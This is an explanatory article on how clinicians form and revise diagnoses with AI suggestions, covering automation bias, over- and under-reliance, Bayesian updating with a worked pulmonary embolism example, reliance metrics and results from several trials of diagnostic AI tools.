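# How clinicians use AI diagnostic suggestions when forming and revising diagnoses

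## How do clinicians reach a diagnosis, and where does AI advice enter?

Diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's symptoms, signs and test results. Doctors do most of this work, along with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and bedside nurses supply many of the observations it depends on. Software has helped with parts of it for decades. A decision support system is software that gives a clinician suggestions or warnings about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. The newest kind uses large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text. They can read a case description and suggest possible diagnoses with reasons.

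The argument for AI diagnostic advice starts with how often diagnosis goes wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, some 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. The review also cites an estimate that such errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people there each year, with fifteen conditions accounting for more than half of the serious harm. A program that reminded clinicians of those fifteen conditions at the right moment could in principle prevent much of that harm. This assumes that a program's accuracy carries over to the person using it, which Sánchez notes is an assumption people seldom examine. Whether a suggestion helps depends in large part on what the clinician is already thinking when it arrives.

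### One patient, from first impression to final diagnosis

*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) describes an older adult with a weakened immune system who has had a long hospital stay and is now suddenly breathless. The patient has a mild fever and a high level of D-dimer, a blood marker that rises when the body breaks down clots. The oxygen level is much lower than the chest X-ray would suggest. Suppose the patient is a 71-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department, and the true cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung.

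The doctor who meets her suspects pneumonia almost at once. This is a diagnostic hypothesis, a possible explanation that the doctor holds until evidence confirms it or rules it out. It comes from an illness script, a mental summary of a disease that links who gets it, what goes wrong in the body and how it usually appears and develops. Fever, breathlessness and a shadow on the X-ray fit the script for pneumonia well. Dual-process theory, the dominant theory of diagnostic reasoning, distinguishes this fast recognition from slow, deliberate analysis, and experts move between the two.

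A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, and the first thing that can go wrong is that the right condition never gets onto it. Working memory holds only about four items, according to Sánchez, so the list in a busy doctor's head is short. The list also depends on how the doctor summarizes the case. "Older woman, fever, short of breath" suggests pneumonia, but a summary that includes the long hospital stay and the oxygen level that doesn't match the X-ray makes a clot hard to leave out. A doctor who has treated pneumonia all week will also tend to overrate its likelihood, an error known as availability bias.

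The clinician then gathers evidence. In the 1970s, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka proposed that clinicians form hypotheses early and then look for data to confirm, reject or reformulate them. If that is right, the early list of hypotheses largely determines which tests the patient gets. A doctor who suspects pneumonia sends blood cultures, while one who suspects a clot orders a CT scan of the lung arteries. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe two errors that can occur at this stage. Confirmation bias, in this case, means giving weight to the fever and explaining away the oxygen level. Search satisficing means that the doctor finds one abnormality, here the shadow, and loses the motivation to look for a second.

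The woman gets antibiotics, and the next day she needs more oxygen. Her doctor should now re-rank the possible diagnoses. A doctor who is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer seen, will conclude that the pneumonia is getting worse. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe a similar error in intensive care, where doctors attribute a septic patient's persistently low oxygen to worsening lung inflammation when the cause is excess fluid, a failing right heart, an embolism or a new infection from the ventilator. They blame the failure to reconsider the diagnosis once the patient's course contradicts it, rather than the initial act of recognition.

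At some point the doctor has to stop investigating and settle on a diagnosis. Doing so before the evidence is sufficient, or before considering the relevant alternatives, is called premature closure. Here the doctor could reasonably stop once a CT scan shows the clot and the clot explains the sudden onset, the D-dimer and the low oxygen. The diagnosis can still be revised, especially in intensive care, where every new blood gas or scan can count against it.

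Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and training aimed only at removing biases has had inconsistent results. Sánchez argues that the evidence therefore does not support blaming errors on fast thinking or expecting that anything that slows the doctor down will prevent them. AI should then help most where it supplies knowledge the clinician lacks, or helps to distinguish two conditions that look alike, without adding to the mental load. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly, but by this reasoning a list of possible diagnoses would help a doctor who forgot about embolism more than one who considered it and wrongly dismissed it.

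### Where the software comes in

The first AI output in this woman's case would probably be about her X-ray. AI image readers analyse a scan or camera picture and mark a suspicious area or give a score. They typically run automatically as soon as the image exists, and during a colonoscopy they mark the live video. Most leave the final reading to a clinician, though Sánchez describes one system for diabetic eye disease that gives its result without a specialist's review. In the emergency department, the software outlines the shadow at the base of the woman's right lung. The outline is accurate, but it makes pneumonia look more likely because a plain X-ray rarely shows a clot.

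An alert might follow a few hours later. Deterioration and sepsis alerts run in the background of the electronic record, recalculating a risk score from vital signs and blood tests. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection.) When the score passes a threshold, a warning appears on a screen or phone, again without anyone asking for it. The clinician sees a level of risk, sometimes with the measurements behind it, but not a diagnosis. A fast pulse, a fever and low oxygen could set off a sepsis alert in a woman whose only problem is a clot. The scores also vary in quality. Sánchez cites an outside check of one sepsis model already in use, which had an area under the curve of 0.63. This means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

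Clinicians seem wary of AI for the very patients these alerts are meant for. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at one health system in Atlanta in early 2025. Three quarters said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient and 44% for a critically ill one. The patients were hypothetical, so the answers show clinicians' attitudes, not what they do when an alert fires.

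Other tools give advice only when the clinician consults them. A diagnosis generator takes the patient's age, symptoms and findings and returns a list of conditions that fit; DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, has done this since the 1980s. Because the list is a differential diagnosis, it is directly relevant to the error of never considering the right condition.

An LLM can produce the same kind of list in a conversation, so the clinician can ask follow-up questions. The best-known medical example in the United States is OpenEvidence. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe it as a search aid in which the clinician types a question or case details in ordinary language and receives an answer with references. Participants in the focus groups behind *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* said they used it like a well-informed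 colleague, giving it laboratory values and working through the differential with it. They also trusted it because it cites sources and, in their opinion, does not make things up. A focus group can't establish whether that opinion is correct. References let the reader check an answer, but the answer may still misstate what they contain.

In a conversation with an AI, the clinician's wording matters a good deal. A clinician who asks "Which antibiotic next for pneumonia that isn't improving?" has already anchored on pneumonia, and a good answer may never mention a clot. Asking "Why is this woman's oxygen so low?" leaves the list of possible diagnoses open. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla et al., 2026), hospital doctors reported using AI to confirm diagnoses they already suspected, among other uses. When used this way, AI enters near the end of the reasoning,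 when the list is already short.

The errors an AI tool can correct depend partly on whether the tool or the doctor starts the exchange. An image reader or an alert can advise a doctor who has no doubts, possibly before they have formed a view. A diagnosis generator or an LLM helps only a doctor who thinks to ask, and one who feels sure the patient has pneumonia has little reason to.

### Relying too much and too little

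Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, and it has two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician follows a wrong suggestion. For example, the sepsis alert fires, the doctor treats the woman for infection, and nobody thinks further about her lungs. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the woman does get her CT scan, but the image reader leaves a small clot in a side branch unmarked. The radiologist may miss it too, having come to expect a mark wherever there is a problem.

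Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a clinician rejects or ignores a correct suggestion that would have improved the decision. For example, an LLM correctly lists pulmonary embolism as the second possibility, but the doctor ignores it because it has appeared on the list for nearly every breathless patient that month. The doctor's reason is understandable, which is part of why under-reliance is hard to correct.

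Appropriate reliance means following suggestions when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong. The doctor who orders the CT scan because of the LLM's list but rejects the sepsis alert's explanation for the fast pulse has done both. One good decision is not enough to show appropriate reliance, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion will also make good decisions whenever the software is right.

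Anchoring overlaps with these categories because the first diagnosis can come from any source. If the doctor first considered pneumonia because of the AI's mark on the X-ray, sticking with it is both anchoring and automation bias. If pneumonia was the doctor's own idea and they stick with it despite the LLM's list, anchoring leads to under-reliance.

Sánchez describes good practice as "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. At the other end of the scale, the clinician anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez proposes these as ways clinicians might behave but did not observe two types of clinician, and nobody has shown that being one type or the other affects patient outcomes.

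### Advice about treatment

Research on clinicians and AI often groups diagnostic advice ("This is probably a pulmonary embolism") with treatment advice ("Start a blood thinner"). The mock alerts that Darla and colleagues showed their interviewees are clearly treatment advice. They came from a trial in which an algorithm identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive with one type of intravenous fluid than with another, and prompts the doctor to change the order. A doctor can accept or refuse that prompt without changing their mind about what is wrong with the patient.

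Treatment advice differs from diagnostic advice because a treatment decision depends on more than the probability of disease. Under the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer proposed in the 1970s, the decision to test or treat depends on how likely the disease was initially, how good the test is, the risks of intervening and the consequences of holding back. A doctor might agree that a patient has a clot and still decide against a blood thinner because the patient bled from an ulcer last month. In a study that counted only accepted recommendations, that decision would look like distrust of the machine. Several well-known experiments in simulated intensive care tested only advice on fluids and on drugs that raise blood pressure. They are good evidence on how doctors handle a machine's recommendation, but much weaker evidence on how doctors revise a differential diagnosis.

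### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US doctors said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who weren't sure what their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

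Use has probably grown since. In surveys that ended in January 2026, Doximity, a professional network that also offers doctors its own AI tools, found that 37% of 3,151 US doctors used AI at least daily. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that a new Doximity survey put the share above half in November.

Usage logs don't depend on people remembering accurately what they do. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes an analysis of 270 million queries that about 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence over two and a half years. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis, which would come to more than 30 million questions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all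 the rage. But who is using it?* reports that treatment and management made up 33.1% of doctors' queries, and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence. Nurse practitioners asked about diagnosis somewhat more often than doctors did, in 17.3% of their queries. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, which is consistent with the idea that clinicians use these tools for subjects they know less about.

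Outside the United States, the figures are lower or older. The publisher Elsevier's worldwide survey, *Clinician of the Future* (2026), found that 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses used AI for work. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2025 survey of 1,005 general practitioners in the United Kingdom, found that 25% used generative AI in practice. Of those, 27% used it to suggest a differential diagnosis, or about 7% of the whole sample.

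Surveys may also miss much of the AI that clinicians use without seeking it out. Hah and Goldin (2021), in *How Clinicians Perceive Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Technologies in Diagnostic Decision Making*, pointed out that clinicians can encounter AI unintentionally, inside systems they already use. For example, a nurse whose ward uses an AI deterioration score may well answer in a survey that she does not use AI at work.

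## How should a suggestion change a diagnosis, and how is the change measured?

An AI suggestion is evidence, like a blood test result. How much it should change a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis depends on how likely the diagnosis seemed beforehand, and on how much more often the software makes that suggestion when the diagnosis is correct than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines these two factors.

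Suppose that before the 71-year-old woman with the undiagnosed clot has her CT scan, her doctor puts the chance of pulmonary embolism at 20%, and an AI tool then flags it. The tool flags 90% of patients who have a clot (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Out of 1,000 patients like her, 200 have a clot, and the tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 160 of the 800 without a clot. So 180 of the 340 flagged patients, or about 53%, have a clot.

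A likelihood ratio makes the calculation quicker. Here it is the share of clot patients the tool flags divided by the share of other patients it flags, or 90% / 20% = 4.5. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1.125, which is again a 53% chance. If the tool had raised no flag, the ratio would have been 10% / 80% = 0.125, and the chance would have fallen to about 3%.

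So even when a fairly good tool flags a condition, the chance that the patient has it is only 53%. That is ample reason to order the scan, but a doctor who took every such flag as the diagnosis would be wrong nearly half the time.

### When the AI has read the same notes

The calculation assumes that the flag is new information. But the doctor got to 20% by reading the woman's notes, which recorded a long hospital stay, raised D-dimer and low oxygen. If the AI used the same notes, it probably flagged her partly because of the D-dimer, which the doctor has already counted.

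The doctor needs the likelihood ratio for patients whose notes resemble this patient's. Among them, the tool might flag 90% of those who have a clot and 45% of those who don't, since nearly everyone with such notes looks suspicious. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and a flag would raise the chance of a clot from 20% to 33% instead of 53%. A manufacturer's accuracy figures don't give this ratio, because they cover all the patients in a validation study, most of whom had different notes.

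An AI suggestion can still be useful when it draws on the same data the doctor has seen. The software may pick up a pattern in the notes that the doctor missed, or weigh the D-dimer more accurately. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and the right response would be no change, only if the software exactly reproduced the doctor's own reasoning.

The same problem arises when a doctor and an LLM name the same disease. Réa-Neto and Vieira give the example of a 74-year-old woman on her tenth day of mechanical ventilation, whose intensive care team already plans to treat her for a suspected embolism. The useful part of the LLM's answer is that it adds two possibilities the team had not listed, air embolism and tumor embolism. The team checks both against her history, finds nothing to support either and keeps its plan. It also notes in her record that the LLM's agreement was not independent confirmation,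 because both had used the same information and assumptions. If the laboratory had mixed up her D-dimer result with another patient's, for example, the error would have affected both conclusions.

An LLM's list of diagnoses also has no known likelihood ratio, and Réa-Neto and Vieira warn that the LLM's stated confidence is not reliably calibrated. Bayes' rule is therefore more useful as a standard for judging how clinicians update than as a bedside calculation.

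### How radiologists depart from the rule

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far professional radiologists depart from Bayesian updating. The 227 participants read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients and used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the patient's clinical history, and whether they saw the probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 AI model that uses only the X-ray. Accuracy here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

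CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its output reduced the average gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history improved their accuracy by 4%. The AI output had no average benefit because radiologists improved when CheXpert was confident that an abnormality was absent, but got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. Since they got worse in some cases, they must have been updating wrongly. Someone who follows Bayes' rule with correct beliefs can't do worse on average for having extra information, because they would give useless information no weight.

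To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

With perfect updating, the radiologists' weights on their own opinion (*d*) and on the AI's evidence (*b*) would both have been 1. Instead, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A model that included this second mistake fitted the data far better than two models in which the radiologists allowed for the overlap.

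If the woman's doctor used the same weights, the flag with a ratio of 4.5 would raise the doctor's estimate from 20% to only about 30%. This happens to be close to the 33% that is correct if the overlap reduces the true ratio to 2. The two mistakes nearly cancel here because double counting makes the flag seem too strong, while the low weight makes it count for too little.

In 22.5% of the assessments, CheXpert's output supported changing the diagnosis in one direction when considered alone, but in the opposite direction when considered with the radiologist's own reading. For example, a radiologist might see an obvious shadow for which CheXpert gives a probability of 30%. That is high for an average patient, so the radiologist becomes more confident. But if CheXpert usually gives 80% for a shadow that obvious, 30% is a reason for doubt. In assessments of this type, seeing CheXpert's output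 moved radiologists' estimates about 4 percentage points further from the expert standard.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if radiologists update like this, a hospital would do best to give most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol made a similar case for separate roles in a 2025 editorial, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The calculation treats the radiologists' mistakes as fixed, but the radiologists had seen only fifty practice examples of CheXpert's output, and 48% of them did improve with it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to generative AI, which gives reasons and alternatives instead of only a probability.

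### The before-and-after table

Estimating those weights required each radiologist to assess the same X-ray with and without the AI, which 68 of the 227 did. Most studies of reliance use a simpler measure, scoring each diagnosis as right or wrong. Each case then has eight possible outcomes, depending on whether the clinician was right before seeing the AI's answer, whether the AI was right, and whether the clinician was right afterwards.

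A lung pathology trial provides enough detail to fill in all eight. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI system that reads microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with the AI's answer and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points, and the four senior ones gained 4.4.

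| AI's answer | Pathologist without AI | Pathologist with AI | What to call it | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement | 4,327 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer lost despite the AI | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | 473 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Under-reliance | 324 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct self-reliance | 22 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | 12 |
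| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected despite the AI | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | 82 |

The usual measures use only the four rows where exactly one of the two, pathologist or AI, started out right. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the clinician's first answer and the AI's are the same, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

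- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician corrected when the AI was right. Here it is 473 out of 797, or 59%.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first answers that the clinician kept when the AI was wrong. Here it is 22 out of 34, or 65%.

Appropriate reliance means scoring high on both measures. A clinician who accepts every AI suggestion scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A cruder measure, the share of final answers that match the AI's, was 93% in this trial, mostly because the pathologist and the AI were usually both right.

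Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found competing definitions. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the measures have had little testing on experts in any field. The review distinguishes reliance from trust, so a survey of clinicians' trust, like the one in Atlanta, can't provide data for any row of the table.

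All these measures score a decision by whether it turned out to be right. But a doctor who acts on a flag indicating that a clot is 53% likely may have decided well even if the scan is clear. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's performance with the best possible result of combining their own predictions with the AI's. In the radiology experiment, an ideal combination would have reached an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for CheXpert alone. This comparison also requires knowing what each person answered before seeing the AI's prediction.

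### One trial, four rates of automation bias

PulmoFoundation's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those (77.5%). Guo and colleagues describe this as a high rate of adopting the AI's errors, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI and changed to the wrong diagnosis with it.

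To know how easily a wrong answer can talk a pathologist out of a right one, one has to start with the pathologists who were right without AI. There were 34 such readings: the 22 that stayed right and the 12 that didn't. All of the following figures could pass for "the automation bias rate":

| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong, how often did the final diagnosis match it? | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
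| When the AI was wrong and the pathologist right without it, how often did the AI's error replace the right answer? | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| When the AI was wrong, how often did its error replace a right answer? | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Across all readings, how often did an AI error replace a right answer? | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

The 35% is the best measure of how persuasive the errors were. The 0.2% measures the total harm, but it is low mainly because this AI was rarely wrong, and a hospital with a less accurate system couldn't expect a rate that low. The 77.5% also includes mistakes the pathologists would have made anyway. Rates from different studies may look alike by coincidence. For example, the 36.1% for a radiology experiment in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* is 65 out of all 180 cases with altered AI output, so it should be compared with the 77.5% or the 10%, not the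 35%.

The 34 readings are also a small sample. Every pathologist saw the same AI answer for a given case, so the 120 wrong readings come from only 15 cases. Even if the 34 readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

The 81 may also include some reliance on bad suggestions. Of these, 45 come from a task in which pathologists had to say which of five sites a metastatic tumor began in. A pathologist could have chosen one wrong site without the AI and then switched to the AI's different wrong site, but the table would record this only as wrong both times. The other three tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong without the AI had already given the AI's wrong answer.

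"Before" and "after" are also loose terms for this trial, because the readings with and without AI took place on different days and half the pathologists did the AI-assisted reading first. In 20 readings, a pathologist who had been right without AI was wrong when the AI suggested the correct answer. The suggestion can hardly explain those errors, but people don't always give the same answer twice, and some of the 12 apparent cases of over-reliance may have the same explanation.

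The trial does show clearly that the pathologists and the AI tended to err on the same slides. Without AI, the pathologists were right in 83% of all readings, but in only 28% (34 of 120) of those where the AI was wrong. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong in about 20 readings. Both were wrong in 86, presumably because a slide that is hard for one is hard for the other. A pathologist's own reading is therefore a weaker check on the AI than you would expect from 83% accuracy.

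Agreement between pathologists is also harder to interpret when they use AI. Guo and colleagues count it as a benefit that the pathologists agreed more with one another when using AI, with a standard agreement score rising from 0.55 to 0.76. Some of that rise reflects better diagnoses. But when two pathologists have seen the same AI answer, the second opinion is a weaker check on the first.

The pathologists in this trial lost far more correct diagnoses by under-relying on the AI than by over-relying on it. They kept a wrong diagnosis 324 times when the AI was right, which accounts for about three quarters of the errors they still made after seeing its suggestions. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of readings, compared with 91.7% for the pathologists with its help. When only one of the two was right, it was the AI 96% of the time, so a pathologist who deferred in every disagreement would have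 been right more often but scored zero on relative self-reliance.

The pathologists saw only the AI's answer. Seeing its confidence as well could have helped them choose when to defer, because all 15 of the AI's errors were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest.

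## Do clinicians diagnose better with AI suggestions than without them?

The pathologists who tested PulmoFoundation were more accurate with it than without it, but they only had to look at a slide and choose from a short list of answers. Working out why a patient is breathless is more open-ended, and researchers have found smaller and less consistent benefits from AI for that kind of diagnosis.

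### The GPT-4 trial of 2024

The best-known trial on this question tested an AI that is now several generations out of date. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test diagnosis outside the clinic. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, while the other half had only the normal resources. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 can't have memorized them.

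For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to two for the findings in its favor and up to two for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned up to two points. If the next steps together also earned up to two, the maximum was 19, which fits the published percentages.

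The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, or about 14.5 points against 14. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As Sánchez points out, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the result isn't evidence that GPT-4 made no difference. The result for final diagnoses is compatible with an even larger benefit. The odds that a final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.0 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

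Goh and colleagues also ran the six cases through GPT-4 themselves, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI. The interval around that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model gave only 18 answers.

GPT-4's 92% is a score on a 19-point scale, in which the final diagnosis counts for only 2 points and the findings for and against count for 12. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?*, an announcement from one of the hospitals involved, calls it "diagnostic accuracy", but it is not the share of cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. If one of the cases had been the 71-year-old woman with the clot, a doctor who filled in the grid perfectly and then chose pneumonia would have scored at least 89%. A doctor who correctly chose the clot but left out the evidence against each diagnosis would have scored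 at most 68%. An LLM can fill in every box in seconds, so some of its lead may reflect more complete writing.

### Why GPT-4's lead didn't carry over

Goh and colleagues' first explanation is that they prompted GPT-4 better than the doctors did. They had refined their prompt over several attempts, and it included both the case and the questions to answer. The doctors had no training in prompting, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used GPT-4 once or never. If prompting skill was the main reason, regular users should have gained more from GPT-4. Doctors who used it more than once a month scored 5 points higher with it than without it, while the others gained nothing, but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

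According to Sánchez, the researchers also said the doctors may have anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that don't fit the doctor's list. The trial didn't test any of these possibilities. It didn't ask doctors for an answer before they consulted GPT-4, so it's hard to tell whether a doctor rejected a good suggestion or never asked for it.

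### A certified tool against ordinary search

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted as a preprint in August 2026, asked doctors for a first answer. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors at seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases taken from published reports. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists, and the diseases were uncommon. One case was a 61-year-old man with Cogan syndrome, who had ringing in his ears, hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes.

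After giving their first answer, half the doctors used Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool certified for medical use in the European Union. The others could use anything except an LLM, according to the registry entry on Syfrah. The figures below come from MedPage Today and from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

| | Doctors with Prof. Valmed | Doctors with ordinary search | Prof. Valmed alone |
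|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
| First choice correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among three choices, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

The percentages are consistent with 42 doctors in the AI group and 40 in the other, which would mean each group went from 28 correct first choices to 42. Without a control group, the AI group's rise from 22.2% to 33.3% would have looked like an effect of the AI, but ordinary searching helped just as much. Searching took more than twice as long, so the time saved is the AI's clearest benefit in this trial.

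Neither trial found a significant gain in accuracy, probably for different reasons. In the 2024 trial, the model scored far above doctors who had access to it. In the other trial, Prof. Valmed was right no more often than the doctors who used it, so they had little to gain by following it more closely. In exploratory analyses, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, which is the opposite of the suggestion that doctors in the 2024 trial dismissed GPT-4's good advice.

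Doctors had the right disease on their list 49.2% of the time with the tool, compared with 39.2% with ordinary search. The tool may have helped, but in a trial this small the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

After doctors in the AI group got help, their average confidence in their diagnoses rose 18 percentage points, from 39% to 57%, while the share of correct diagnoses rose 11 points, from 22% to 33%. Confidence also rose more than accuracy in the control group, so the AI doesn't seem to be the particular cause. Looking something up may make people more confident whether or not they find the answer.

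### Trials with better results

Ahn, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of an Evidence-Based Large Language Model (LLM) Diagnostic Decision Support System*, reported slightly better diagnoses with AI in South Korea. They assigned 118 doctors with recent emergency department experience to receive suggestions with reasons from an LLM tool called Ask Avo, its suggestions without reasons, or no AI. The three vignettes described flare-ups of chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease and Crohn's disease. Emergency specialists rated how appropriate each diagnosis was on a five-point scale. The average was 4.07 with AI and 3.99 without it.

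That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Conditions also favored the tool, since the researchers chose diseases it already covered, and a panel of emergency doctors judged essentially all its suggestions either in line with guidelines or clinically valid. On the other hand, the doctors without AI already scored close to 4 out of 5, which left little room to improve. Doctors who saw Ask Avo's reasons didn't trust it more than those who saw only its suggestions.

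Medical students gained more than the doctors in ALLIANCE, a later trial by some of the same researchers. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with an LLM were significantly more accurate than students with conventional resources, and also more accurate than the LLM alone. The students with the LLM took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287, whereas the doctors in ALLIANCE finished sooner with theirs. The students may have checked the suggestions more carefully or had more to learn from them, but the two trials differed in too many ways to tell.

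*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, from the same group as the 2024 trial, tested decisions about treatment and follow-up rather than diagnosis, and had a better result. In it, 92 doctors decided what to do next in five cases, for example whether to biopsy a mass in the lung or wait. Half had GPT-4. Cohen, in *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, reports that the doctors with GPT-4 performed as well as the chatbot alone, which outperformed doctors with only conventional resources. Doctors using GPT-4 therefore got the full benefit of the model's advantage in these decisions, although the same model had barely helped doctors with diagnosis.

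Input from doctors also improved the diagnoses of generative AI models in complex cases, according to a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarized in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*.

All the trials with published results here used models that newer ones have since replaced. *Reasoning Enrichment With Feedback From IA in NEphrology Trial* (2025) registers a trial in kidney medicine that uses a GPT-5-class model set to high reasoning effort. The trial tests whether seeing the model's suggestions helps doctors make more correct diagnoses and whether it changes their confidence.

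### Better than the doctor, but not better than the AI

Saying that AI helps can mean that doctors do better with it than without it, or that a doctor and AI together do better than either one alone. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists did better with PulmoFoundation than without it, but PulmoFoundation alone was more accurate than the pathologists who used it.

People usually seem to do better with AI than without it. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* describes a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but no better than AI alone. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), working together improved on people's results when people were better than the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the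 AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task, and most took place before doctors had LLMs.

When an AI is more accurate than a doctor, the doctor will find it hard to improve on the AI's diagnoses. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 75. Both are right in 70 cases, only the AI in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. To do better than the AI alone, the doctor has to correct more of its errors than they introduce. If they wrongly overrule the AI in a quarter of the 20 cases, they lose 5 correct diagnoses and can only break even by overruling it in all 5 cases where only the doctor is right. If the doctor is the more accurate of the two, the numbers are reversed, and the doctor can benefit from the few cases where only the AI is right.

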